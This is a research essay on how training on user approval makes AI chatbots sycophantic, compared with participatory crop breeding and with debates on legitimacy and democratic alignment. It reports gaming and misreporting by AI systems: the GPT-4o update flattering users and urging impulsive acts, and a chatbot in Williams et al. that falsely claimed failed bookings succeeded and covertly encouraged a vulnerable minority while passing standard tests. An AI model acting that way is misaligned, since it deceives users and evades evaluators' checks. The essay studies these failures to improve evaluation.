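OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily.

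For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' clicks score it 3 points above. Training on the main signal alone would favor the frank answer. But if clicks make up 30 percent of the reward and the main signal 70 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points, so training favors flattery even though nobody chose it as a goal.

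The updated model complimented people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec discouraged it. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

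The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery when their clicks train the model, they will probably also reward it when their clicks test the model.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to take hands-on testing more seriously and to let bad behavior block a launch even when users' ratings look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That change would help, but a company that trains on long-term satisfaction needs to test against some other outcome.

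OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not give results for a model trained without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

### Training on approval alone

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of traveling. When the researchers filtered problematic conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but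 the chatbot still learned to talk users out of traveling, which is harder to detect.

In another set, people told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and the researchers varied what share of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2 percent would, the chatbot learned to recognize those people from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

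The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment does not show how often real ratings have this effect. But it shows why an organizer should not rely on averages, which can look fine while a system harms a small group.

### How much real people reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on conflicts with friends, relatives and others. Some participants received replies that endorsed their behavior, and others received critical ones. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. But those who read them were 21 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship in imagined conflicts, and 10 percent less willing when they discussed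 a conflict of their own. This also harms the other person in the conflict, who was not asked to rate the replies.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so they show that people prefer endorsement to criticism, but not that they want as much flattery as possible. Other evidence suggests they do not. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions told to flatter people and a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly above the ordinary one. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 1,500 people, and reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that extra flattery made a chatbot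 seem less useful and less enjoyable. Ratings may therefore discourage frankness without encouraging ever more flattery.

How strongly ratings favor agreement also depends on how an organizer collects them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, which is not a problem. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and answers, so it is unclear which of these an organizer should copy.

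Users' ratings may not be the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the flattery to the text and example answers that developers choose for earlier stages.

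The measurements are open to dispute. Some tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes up how far the objection moves the model with how firmly the model initially held its answer. Still, an organizer should test the model before and after it learns from users' ratings. Otherwise, people may blame users for flattery that was already there.

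### People reward what they can see when they judge

People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge learns the outcome before rating. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings made immediately after the conversation, and another on ratings made after the judge had seen a simulated result of the purchase. An AI model acted as the judge during training. Then 200 people used the chatbots to look for products with a required feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could check whether a product had the feature.

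| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings made in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome was known barely indicated which chatbot was better. The purchases were imaginary, and each one's success depended on a single hidden fact. Hindsight about career or marriage advice would come later and be harder to interpret.

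The covariance formula for training shows when immediate ratings do harm. Let U be the true value of an answer to the user, and let e be the error in the rating, so that the reward is U + e. When the reward is small relative to β,

change in average U ≈ Cov(U, U + e) / β = [Var(U) + Cov(U, e)] / β

If the errors in people's ratings (e) are unrelated to the answers' true value (U), their covariance is zero and training still makes answers better on average. Training makes answers worse on average when people overrate the worse ones so much that the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of U.

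Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. Half of the chatbot's answers admit this, so the customer buys nothing, which has a value of 0. The other half claim that one television has it. The customer buys that television expecting a value of 1 and gets −1, so the error is 2. The true value U has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.5 with the error. Training lowers the average true value by 0.25/β and raises the average rating by the same amount.

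### What farmers cannot see in the field

Farmers who judge a standing crop have to guess in the same way, because they cannot see whether insects will get into the stored grain or whether a disease will attack the variety three years later. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reports that farmers can reject improved rice over such traits, including how it tastes the day after cooking. In Ethiopia, farmers' appreciation scores for wheat weakly predicted yield, but Gesesse and colleagues collected the scores at flowering, when there was no grain to cook or store.

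Many trials assess crops only in the field. *Gender inclusivity through maize breeding in Africa* notes that farmers sometimes just tour a trial and fill in a survey. *Addressing gendered varietal and trait preferences in West African maize* describes a study in which researchers asked farmers which visible traits had influenced their choice, so the answers could not cover taste.

Other projects let people use the crop before the final judgment. *Examining gendered cassava trait preferences through commercial seed business* describes a Nigerian trial in which 320 farmers and processors evaluated 30 varieties of cassava at several points between planting and the finished food. Their choices depended on processing and food quality as well as yield. The results informed the release of two varieties especially popular with women who processed their own cassava. *Farmer participatory evaluation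 of Amaranthus cruentus L. breeding lines* describes a trial of amaranth, a leafy vegetable, in which farmers scored the plots by eye and researchers ran a separate taste test after cooking. Keeping the two scores apart lets a breeder see when they conflict.

It also helps to include some bad examples. *An interdisciplinary and participatory methodology to improve user acceptability* describes a method in which processors of root crops and bananas work with the varieties they like most and least, and researchers interview them before, during and after the work. People who handle a bad variety can point out faults they might not otherwise think to mention.

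### High-yielding rice that farmers did not prefer

*Addressing genetic improvement and on-farm diversity through farmer participatory breeding* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2002) reports a case in Uttar Pradesh, India, where farmers judged yield well but did not always choose the highest-yielding rice. In 2001, nine farmers in three villages each grew five kinds of rice under their own management. Averaged by variety, farmers' visual ratings of yield correlated with measured yield at 0.90. Overall preferences correlated with measured yield at 0.87 for breeders but only 0.67 for farmers. Yield could therefore account for 76 percent (0.87 squared) of the variation in breeders' preferences and 45 percent (0.67 squared) of the variation in farmers' preferences.

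The farmers could evidently see which rice yielded more, so misjudging yield explains little of the difference. Some of it may be noise, since the trial was small, and the rest probably reflects other things the farmers wanted. The questionnaires showed no clear reason why they did not prefer one high-yielding variety.

We learn more from what farmers grew over the next seasons than from their scores. The project listed one variety with a modest yield as preferred and two with higher yields as not preferred, then counted the farmers who grew them in two districts.

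| Variety | Project's verdict | Yield in Faizabad, 2001 (tonnes per hectare) | Growers in Faizabad, 2000 and 2001 | Growers in Siddharthnagar, 2000 and 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDRSB-9830102 | Preferred | 2.5–3.6 | 18, then 23 | None listed, then 5 |
| NDRSB-9730020 | Not preferred | 4.2–5.8 | 3, then 9 | 12, then 19 |
| NDR-40032 | Not preferred | 3.2–4.1 | 2, then 4 | 8, then 8 |

The verdicts fit conditions in Faizabad, where the project's villages were prone to drought and farmers wanted rice that tolerated it and ripened fairly early. More farmers there grew the modest yielder in the second year, after their neighbors had tried it. In Siddharthnagar, where farmers wanted slightly later rice that could survive flooding, the highest yielder of the three became the most widely grown variety on the project's list. These choices look more like a fuller objective, suited to local conditions,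 than like an error.

But some farmers may have been wrong at first. The number growing the highest-yielding variety in Faizabad tripled, although better access to seed could also explain the increase. Farmers also gave up some of their own earlier choices after tasting the rice, milling it or seeing it in a drought. To check, the researchers could have told farmers the measured yields, let them cook and store each variety, and asked again. Farmers who still turned down the higher-yielding variety would show that they valued something else more, while any who switched to it would show that their first judgment had missed something.

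### Four checks

An organizer can run the same kind of test on a chatbot by training one version on the participants' choices and another on the designers', then having people use a version without knowing which one it is. Participants should help choose the outcomes to measure before training starts, because designers who choose alone may measure only what their own version does well. Neither version should be trained on those outcomes.

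| Check | Result that counts against the participants' objective | Result that counts against the designers' objective |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed judgments | People prefer the participants' version at first, but switch to the designers' version once they know how things turned out | People still prefer the participants' version once they know how things turned out |
| Measured outcomes | The participants' version gets better ratings but leaves users or other people worse off | The designers' version does better on the company's tests, but people do no better with it |
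| Expert review of facts | The answers that participants preferred contain more factual errors | The answers that designers preferred contain more errors, or experts confirm something that only the participants had noticed |
| Fresh participants | New affected users do not share the original group's preference | New affected users share it, and their outcomes are at least as good |

Asking users again after weeks of use can reveal that a chatbot's appeal is wearing off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found friend-like versions 11 percentage points more engaging than colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that collected ratings only in the first session would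 have overestimated how much people would like the friendlier versions later.

Waiting before asking users for a final judgment is not always enough, because some effects are invisible to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people using a flattering chatbot kept rating it as more helpful than others rated a neutral one. Yet the flattered group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Participants could not have noticed this difference, because each of them used only one version. An organizer should therefore tell them how the groups compared before asking for a final judgment. Some may still choose the flattering version because it makes them feel understood. That is reasonable if the downside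 is theirs alone, but they cannot accept one on behalf of their friends.

Measured outcomes can count against either side. In Naveed and Fain's second study, people used different versions of the chatbot to improve emails they had written. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, so a designer who insisted on the accurate version for that task would have little evidence that it helped. Accuracy could matter more in medical advice. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most flattering one 9 percent. Advice from a flattering chatbot can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot flattered people, yet they made more accurate decisions than people who had no chatbot.

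Someone also has to measure what happens to people who never use the system. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants received a reply from an AI and then wrote to the other person in the conflict. When the AI's reply was critical, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent when it endorsed them. For a clinic's chatbot, the organizer might ask relatives whether they had to correct its advice, and nurses whether they got more calls.

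Expert review works best when it is limited to facts. A doctor can say whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether a letter sounds kind. In Rwanda, a plant pathologist removed the most disease-prone beans and let farmers choose from the rest. Reviewers of preference data can similarly mark which of the users' claims are wrong, then check whether raters rewarded agreement with those claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader for this, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers on 92 percent of 299 examples. Experts should also see the reasons participants gave, since a patient may know that people cannot follow a medically correct instruction.

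Repeating the evaluation with new participants shows whether the wider affected group shares the panel's preference. *Participatory evaluation guides the development and selection of farmers' preferred rice varieties* describes six years of trials in which 681 people scored rice for coastal areas. Of 30 entries, 11 ranked among the top four at least once, and the favorites sometimes changed from one year to the next. Weather and location changed as well as the judges, which is another reason to repeat a trial before acting on its results.

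A new panel can still miss the people most at risk. If 2 percent of users are as easily led as those in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a random panel of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Even if it includes two, their results will barely change the average. The organizer should recruit extra people from the groups that a bad answer could hurt most, and report their results separately.

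## How to tell a changed objective from greater acceptance

People often judge a decision as fairer if they had a say in it, even when their input made no difference. If participants trust a new chatbot more than the old one, it may be only because someone asked for their opinion. An organizer therefore has to measure trust separately from the four places to look for a changed objective (stated wishes, the formal objective, the system's behavior, and outcomes).

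### Having a say without having influence

Bies's *Beyond 'Voice'* cites research showing that people who can speak before a decision judge the procedure as fairer, even when the result goes against them. Psychologists call this the voice effect. Decision-makers who justify their decisions also seem fairer, and this effect is independent of voice. A company could therefore improve its standing with users by explaining its rules well, without consulting anyone.

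An opportunity to speak may make a process seem fairer even to people who don't use it. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 students in which having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If chatbot users react the same way, a feedback button that hardly anyone presses could make the product seem fairer.

People with a say may see a process as fairer because they expect to get more of what they want. In experiments on competitions, giving everyone a say made people more confident of winning, even though it gave nobody an advantage. But this confidence accounted for only part of the effect on perceived fairness.

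Real influence can also raise perceived fairness. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) cites studies of dividing resources in which people who could adjust the result thought it was fairer. It asks whether this is partly the IKEA effect, the tendency to value things more after helping to make them. If so, people who really changed a system may overrate the change.

People can also come to accept a decision they didn't change for good reasons, such as learning why others want it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a visual display shows those experiences alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomized experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Exploring the display still raised their trust, their understanding of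 other people's views and their sense that the decisions were legitimate. Since they hadn't gotten their way, a better result for them cannot explain the change.

There is less evidence on whether people trust AI rules more when the public helped write them. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* asked Americans to choose among six arrangements for overseeing AI. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government, a foreign government, a private company or no oversight. None of the options was a public panel, so the survey shows that people care who is in charge, but it doesn't measure what public input would add. A better test would show everyone the same chatbot rules and randomly vary whether the description credits company staff or a public panel with writing them.

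Such a test should also vary whether the company followed the panel's advice, because a company that asks for advice and ignores it may be trusted less than one that never asked. Germann, Marien and Muradova (*Scaling Up?*, 2022) designed a survey experiment in Ireland around the same concern about citizens' panels. They point out that earlier research had not considered the damage that might result when a government does not follow a panel's recommendations.

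### Twelve people and the agents they helped design

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows how poorly participants' trust in a system can match its performance. Fell worked with 12 people in the UK to design AI agents that would answer questions about home energy as the participants would. The questions covered topics on which few people have settled views, such as electricity prices and car charging.

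Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes. GPT-5, running in Microsoft's Copilot, turned the answers into a written description for the agent. In an interview planned to last an hour, the participant corrected the description and added to it. One wanted the agent to take into account that they would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows". Participants could then answer three energy scenarios and compare their answers with the agent's. When the two differed significantly, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the scenario again. Afterward, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five scenarios, and the participants did not see their agents' answers.

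Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But on individual answers, some agents always took the same side as their person, while others almost always took the opposite side.

The agents also resembled one another more than the people did. On a numerical question, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. When asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, some people chose "neither", but no agent did, and agents expressed strong views more often. The agents tended to cite principles such as choice and transparency, while people mentioned a sick child or a television program.

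The mismatches between people and their agents sometimes all went the same way. One scenario proposed slowing car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favor and the person was against it. Several people worried about needing the car urgently, but the agents had no information about this because the interviews had not covered car charging.

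A participant who sees only one agent cannot notice such patterns. Fell found that agents matched people best on questions where the people mostly agreed with each other. Suppose 9 of the 12 people support a proposal and every agent supports it too. Nine participants will see a match, although the agents could have produced it without any information about them. An organizer can check for this by also comparing each agent's answers with those of the other participants. If an agent matches the other participants as well as it matches its own person, the personal description has not improved the match.

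Fell calls the likely causes, taken together, an "overtrust engine". Participants saw only a few tests, and most of these ended well because Fell revised the description after a bad result. The Barnum effect, the tendency to see general statements (such as a psychic's) as personal, may also have contributed. Participants may have wanted something they helped make to succeed, and so paid more attention to matches than to misses.

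The agents' answers could also make participants look good. One participant thought that a discounted energy rate for struggling households should vary by time of day, to discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The agent pointed out that such households might find it hard to change when they use power. The participant decided that the agent had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Here the participant shifted toward the agent's view, which also produces agreement between them.

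For this reason, Fell does not assume that the later answers show what participants truly wanted. People may answer questions about an unfamiliar subject differently from one week to the next, so some mismatches could be ordinary inconsistency. But inconsistency does not easily explain why the agents were so alike.

Because there were only 12 people, Fell uses the counts to describe only this group. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share between about half and nearly all. All the agents also ran on the same model.

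The most serious limitation is that all the participants helped shape their agents. Without a comparison group whose agents came from the survey alone, the study cannot show that participation raised trust, and a larger sample would not fix this. Almost all the participants liked the first description of themselves before editing it, so its flattering tone may explain much of their trust. The study shows that people can endorse a system that often gets their views wrong. Fell suggests telling users how limited the testing was, restricting agents to subjects on which they have matched their users, and presenting them as well-informed advisers rather than as copies of the user.

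### Why farmers adopt a variety

Higher adoption doesn't prove that participation produced a better-suited variety, though breeders often treat it as proof. *On-farm performance and farmers' participatory assessment of new stress-tolerant maize hybrids* (Worku, De Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which participatory selection increased adoption. In a rice program in Nepal, for example, farmers quickly took up the varieties they liked best, and the most widely adopted one performed much better than conventionally bred rice. But farmers who take part also become familiar with the new varieties, often get seed, and may feel that the winner is partly theirs, all of which could raise adoption even if a breeder had chosen the variety alone.

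A better variety doesn't necessarily spread by itself. In trials in four East African countries, Worku and colleagues found that new maize hybrids yielded 18 percent more than popular commercial ones under farmers' conditions. Yet the average hybrid that farmers grow in sub-Saharan Africa is 13 years old, compared with 5 to 8 years elsewhere.

Randomized trials suggest that access to seed explains much of this adoption. *Impact of production- and consumption-oriented interventions on crop varietal adoption* (Ragasa, Oyinbo and Ma, 2025) reports a three-year trial in northern Nigeria of trial seed packs, activities that promoted the crops as food, and farming lessons, separately or in combination. The seed packs raised the share of farmers adopting the promoted maize and cowpea varieties by 42 to 44 percentage points, although none of the measures involved farmers in breeding.

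How well the varieties suited farmers probably mattered too, because farmers rated them very highly after trying them. Plots with the promoted varieties yielded 16 to 25 percent more maize and 70 percent more cowpea than plots with traditional ones. If farmers planted the new seed on their better land, that could explain some of the difference.

*How we used coordinated trials and meta-analysis to evaluate interventions* (Kramer, Trachtman and Więcek) describes six trials that separate growing a variety from eating it. Farmers received seed, a cooking demonstration with a free sample of the food, both, or neither. *Accelerating Varietal Turnover* (Abate, 2024) lists one trial each in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and two in Uganda.

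The Ethiopian trial covered wheat and teff, a small-grained cereal, and involved 1,800 farmers in 120 villages. Farmers who received seed planted more of the promoted varieties the following season. Food samples alone had no significant effect, probably because the seed was hard to buy locally. Adding food samples to the seed packs increased planting modestly further. Farmers may well choose a variety for its taste, as they did in earlier breeding projects, but only if they can get the seed.

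These trials varied farmers' access to seed and their experience of the crop, but not whether they helped select the variety. No randomized trial appears to have compared villages that helped choose a variety with villages that received the same variety and amount of seed without taking part. We therefore don't know how much of the adoption in participatory projects comes from a sense of ownership.

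Breeders can partly separate fit from familiarity by hiding the varieties' names. Worku and colleagues recommend double-blind evaluation, in which neither the farmers nor the interviewers know which variety is in which plot. If farmers prefer a variety only when they know its name, something other than the plant is influencing them. Farmers may still recognize a plant they have grown for years, and regular users of a chatbot may likewise recognize a version by its style.

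### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a show of participation hides a lack of real influence. They note that designers have used participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product, and that development agencies have used them to overcome local opposition. In both cases, the organizers wanted acceptance from the start. Some cities now require public workshops before they approve building projects, but experts can hold these without acting on anything residents say.

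Sloane and colleagues also object to participation that people don't know about or don't get paid for. People who solve online puzzles to prove they are human may be labeling images for a company's model. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work" and distinguish it from consultation, which is usually brief, and from "participation as justice", which requires a long-term partnership for mutual benefit.

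Sloane and colleagues see a conflict between partnerships with affected users and the way technology companies grow. A company wants to sell its product in new places at little extra cost, but good participation depends on local circumstances and costs money each time. The patients of one clinic might shape the first version of a chatbot, but they will have little influence once the company has sold it to 500 other clinics. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out, pay those who contribute and set aside money for continued participation. They also propose a searchable database of participation projects that failed.

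*ONION* (Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich, 2025) summarizes concerns that companies will co-opt participation, that there are no clear standards for evaluating it, and that persistent power imbalances create a "participatory ceiling" for large models. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) cites a review in which many projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Such a project could leave participants agreeing more with the designers and report this as a success.

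Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder. People must first understand what they are joining, then be free to refuse, and then be able to shape the outcome. Fell's participants gave informed consent and could change their agents' descriptions, but they had no control over the model that made the agents so similar.

The critics have identified a real risk, but they argue mainly from examples and do not measure how often it occurs. Some of their remedies, such as paying raters and asking for their consent, would treat raters more fairly without changing what the model optimizes. Participation that changes nothing is also not always participation-washing, since a company that asks for reactions and says clearly that it will decide for itself has not misled anyone.

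### Whether legitimacy is worth having for its own sake

Participation may be worthwhile even if it does not improve the product. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people can reject a system that works well if they cannot see who wrote its rules, why the rules bind them or how to get a decision reviewed. It defines legitimacy as people's recognition that someone is exercising power rightfully. This is perceived legitimacy, and the voice effect could raise it without the company giving up any power. But the article also says that people must be able to contest decisions in a way that is "real rather than theatrical", so perception alone would not be enough.

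Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the case for letting affected people, instead of experts, decide what rules an AI system should follow. One set of arguments is that this would produce better rules, because people may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts may have biases that disadvantage certain groups. But people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, so advocates would have to show that affected people would be better off.

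Large groups may also be more reliable than small ones. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but it is wrong just as often if each voter's chance is only 40 percent. Users who all enjoy flattery are likely to make the same mistake about which advice is good. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, while many people favor democratic alignment because they doubt that anyone can know one.

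The other main argument does not depend on getting better rules. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, the company behind it is holding customers to a moral standard that they may not share. Reasonable people disagree about such standards, so the company cannot justify the restriction by proving that its standard is correct. Giving affected people a say might justify it instead. Steingrüber and Baum find this argument promising, but point out that its supporters have to establish four claims:

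1. An AI system's rules can coerce the people who use it.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

Whether the assistant coerces anyone depends on what alternatives people have. A customer who can easily buy meat elsewhere is no more coerced than someone who walks into a vegan shop. If everyone has to shop through the same assistant, its refusal is much harder to escape. A regulator could prevent coercion without any vote by ensuring people can choose among systems with different rules.

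If people are uncertain about morality, they might also be uncertain whether coercion is wrong. Supporters of democratic alignment can reply that they are more confident that coercion is wrong than they are about most moral questions. Experts might also justify a rule without being certain that it is right. They could weight each moral theory by how plausible it seems, score every option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Supporters would then have to explain why this method is not good enough.

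Democratic procedures also need justification, because somebody has to decide who votes and how, and people may reasonably object to those decisions. The rules that everyone accepts may also be too few to guide a system, and adding more would again impose standards on people who reject them. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them, with safeguards to keep any one company or set of values from dominating.

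The argument from coercion is strongest where people have no real alternative, such as at a clinic or a benefits office. It also requires participants to have real power, because a process can justify rules only if it could have changed them. If patients could have rejected a clinic's rules but chose to keep them, the rules have gained legitimacy while the objective has stayed the same. An organizer can show that participants had this power by announcing beforehand which results would lead to which changes.

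### An experiment that separates the effects

The seed trials suggest a way to tell a changed objective from greater acceptance. An organizer can vary whether people take part and whether developers use the input, so that every combination occurs.

The organizer recruits affected users and randomly assigns half of them to rate answers and discuss rules. The others spend as much time using a chatbot but give no opinions, so that practice alone cannot explain a difference. Developers then train one version on the participants' input and another on the designers' choices. Within each half, the organizer randomly assigns people to one of the two versions. Participants should know from the start that their version may not reflect their input, or the experiment would be a form of participation-washing. Nobody learns which version they have until after the first measurements.

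Suppose average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, comes out as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Version trained on participants' input | Version trained on designers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 74 | 70 |
| Did not take part | 62 | 60 |

Trust is 14 points higher among people who took part and received the participants' version of the chatbot than among people who did neither. Taking part raises trust by 10 points even when the version doesn't use their input, while using the input adds only 2 points among people who did not take part. A company that compared only the first two groups might wrongly credit the whole 14-point difference to users' influence on the chatbot.

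Existing studies cover only part of this table. Anthropic's comparison of models trained on public and company rules varied the columns but not the rows, and all of Fell's participants belong in the top-left cell.

The organizer also has to measure how the chatbot and the users behave. The earlier comparison of trained models, with its repeated training run, shows whether the objective changed. To check whether users' trust is deserved, the organizer can include some questions the chatbot gets wrong and count how often people accept the wrong answers. If taking part makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, it has made them less careful.

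If the chatbot's behavior changes and trust rises, participation has probably changed the objective, and people accept the result. The trust may still come from taking part, so the organizer should check whether people who did not take part also trust the participants' version more. If they do, the trust probably comes from the new behavior. The organizer still has to check whether that behavior leaves people better off.

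Involving users may instead change a system's behavior without changing how much they trust it. They might not notice the change, or some might like it and others dislike it. For example, a clinic's chatbot might learn to ask about a rare but dangerous symptom, which most patients will never have. A company that judged user involvement by satisfaction scores would cancel it even though it worked.

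If trust rises but the chatbot's behavior stays the same, the likely explanation is the voice effect or a better understanding of the existing rules. The company should not claim that users shaped the chatbot. It can still defend the process if participants had the power to change the rules and decided to keep them. If participants wrongly believe they changed something, the company is benefiting from their mistake and ought to correct it.

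If neither the objective nor acceptance changes, the process may have had no effect, but the organizer should check the experiment before concluding that. The candidate answers may have been too similar for people's choices to matter, or there may have been too few people. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting an average effect of 5 points takes about 125 people in each of the four groups. Detecting whether taking part raises trust by 5 points more with one version than with the other takes about 500 per group.

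After the first measurements, the organizer should tell all participants which version of the chatbot they used, then ask about trust again. If people whose input went unused trust the chatbot less than people who were never asked, consulting them and ignoring their input did more harm than not consulting them. A survey taken before participants learned which version they had used would have missed that harm.

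Breeders could run the same experiment with whole villages, since neighbors share seed and opinions. Only some villages would help select a variety. Half the villages in each group would then receive the farmers' choice and half the breeder's, in equal amounts and in identical bags marked with code numbers. Both varieties would have to be on sale nearby at the same price afterward, so that researchers could count how many farmers still grew each one several seasons after the free seed ran out.
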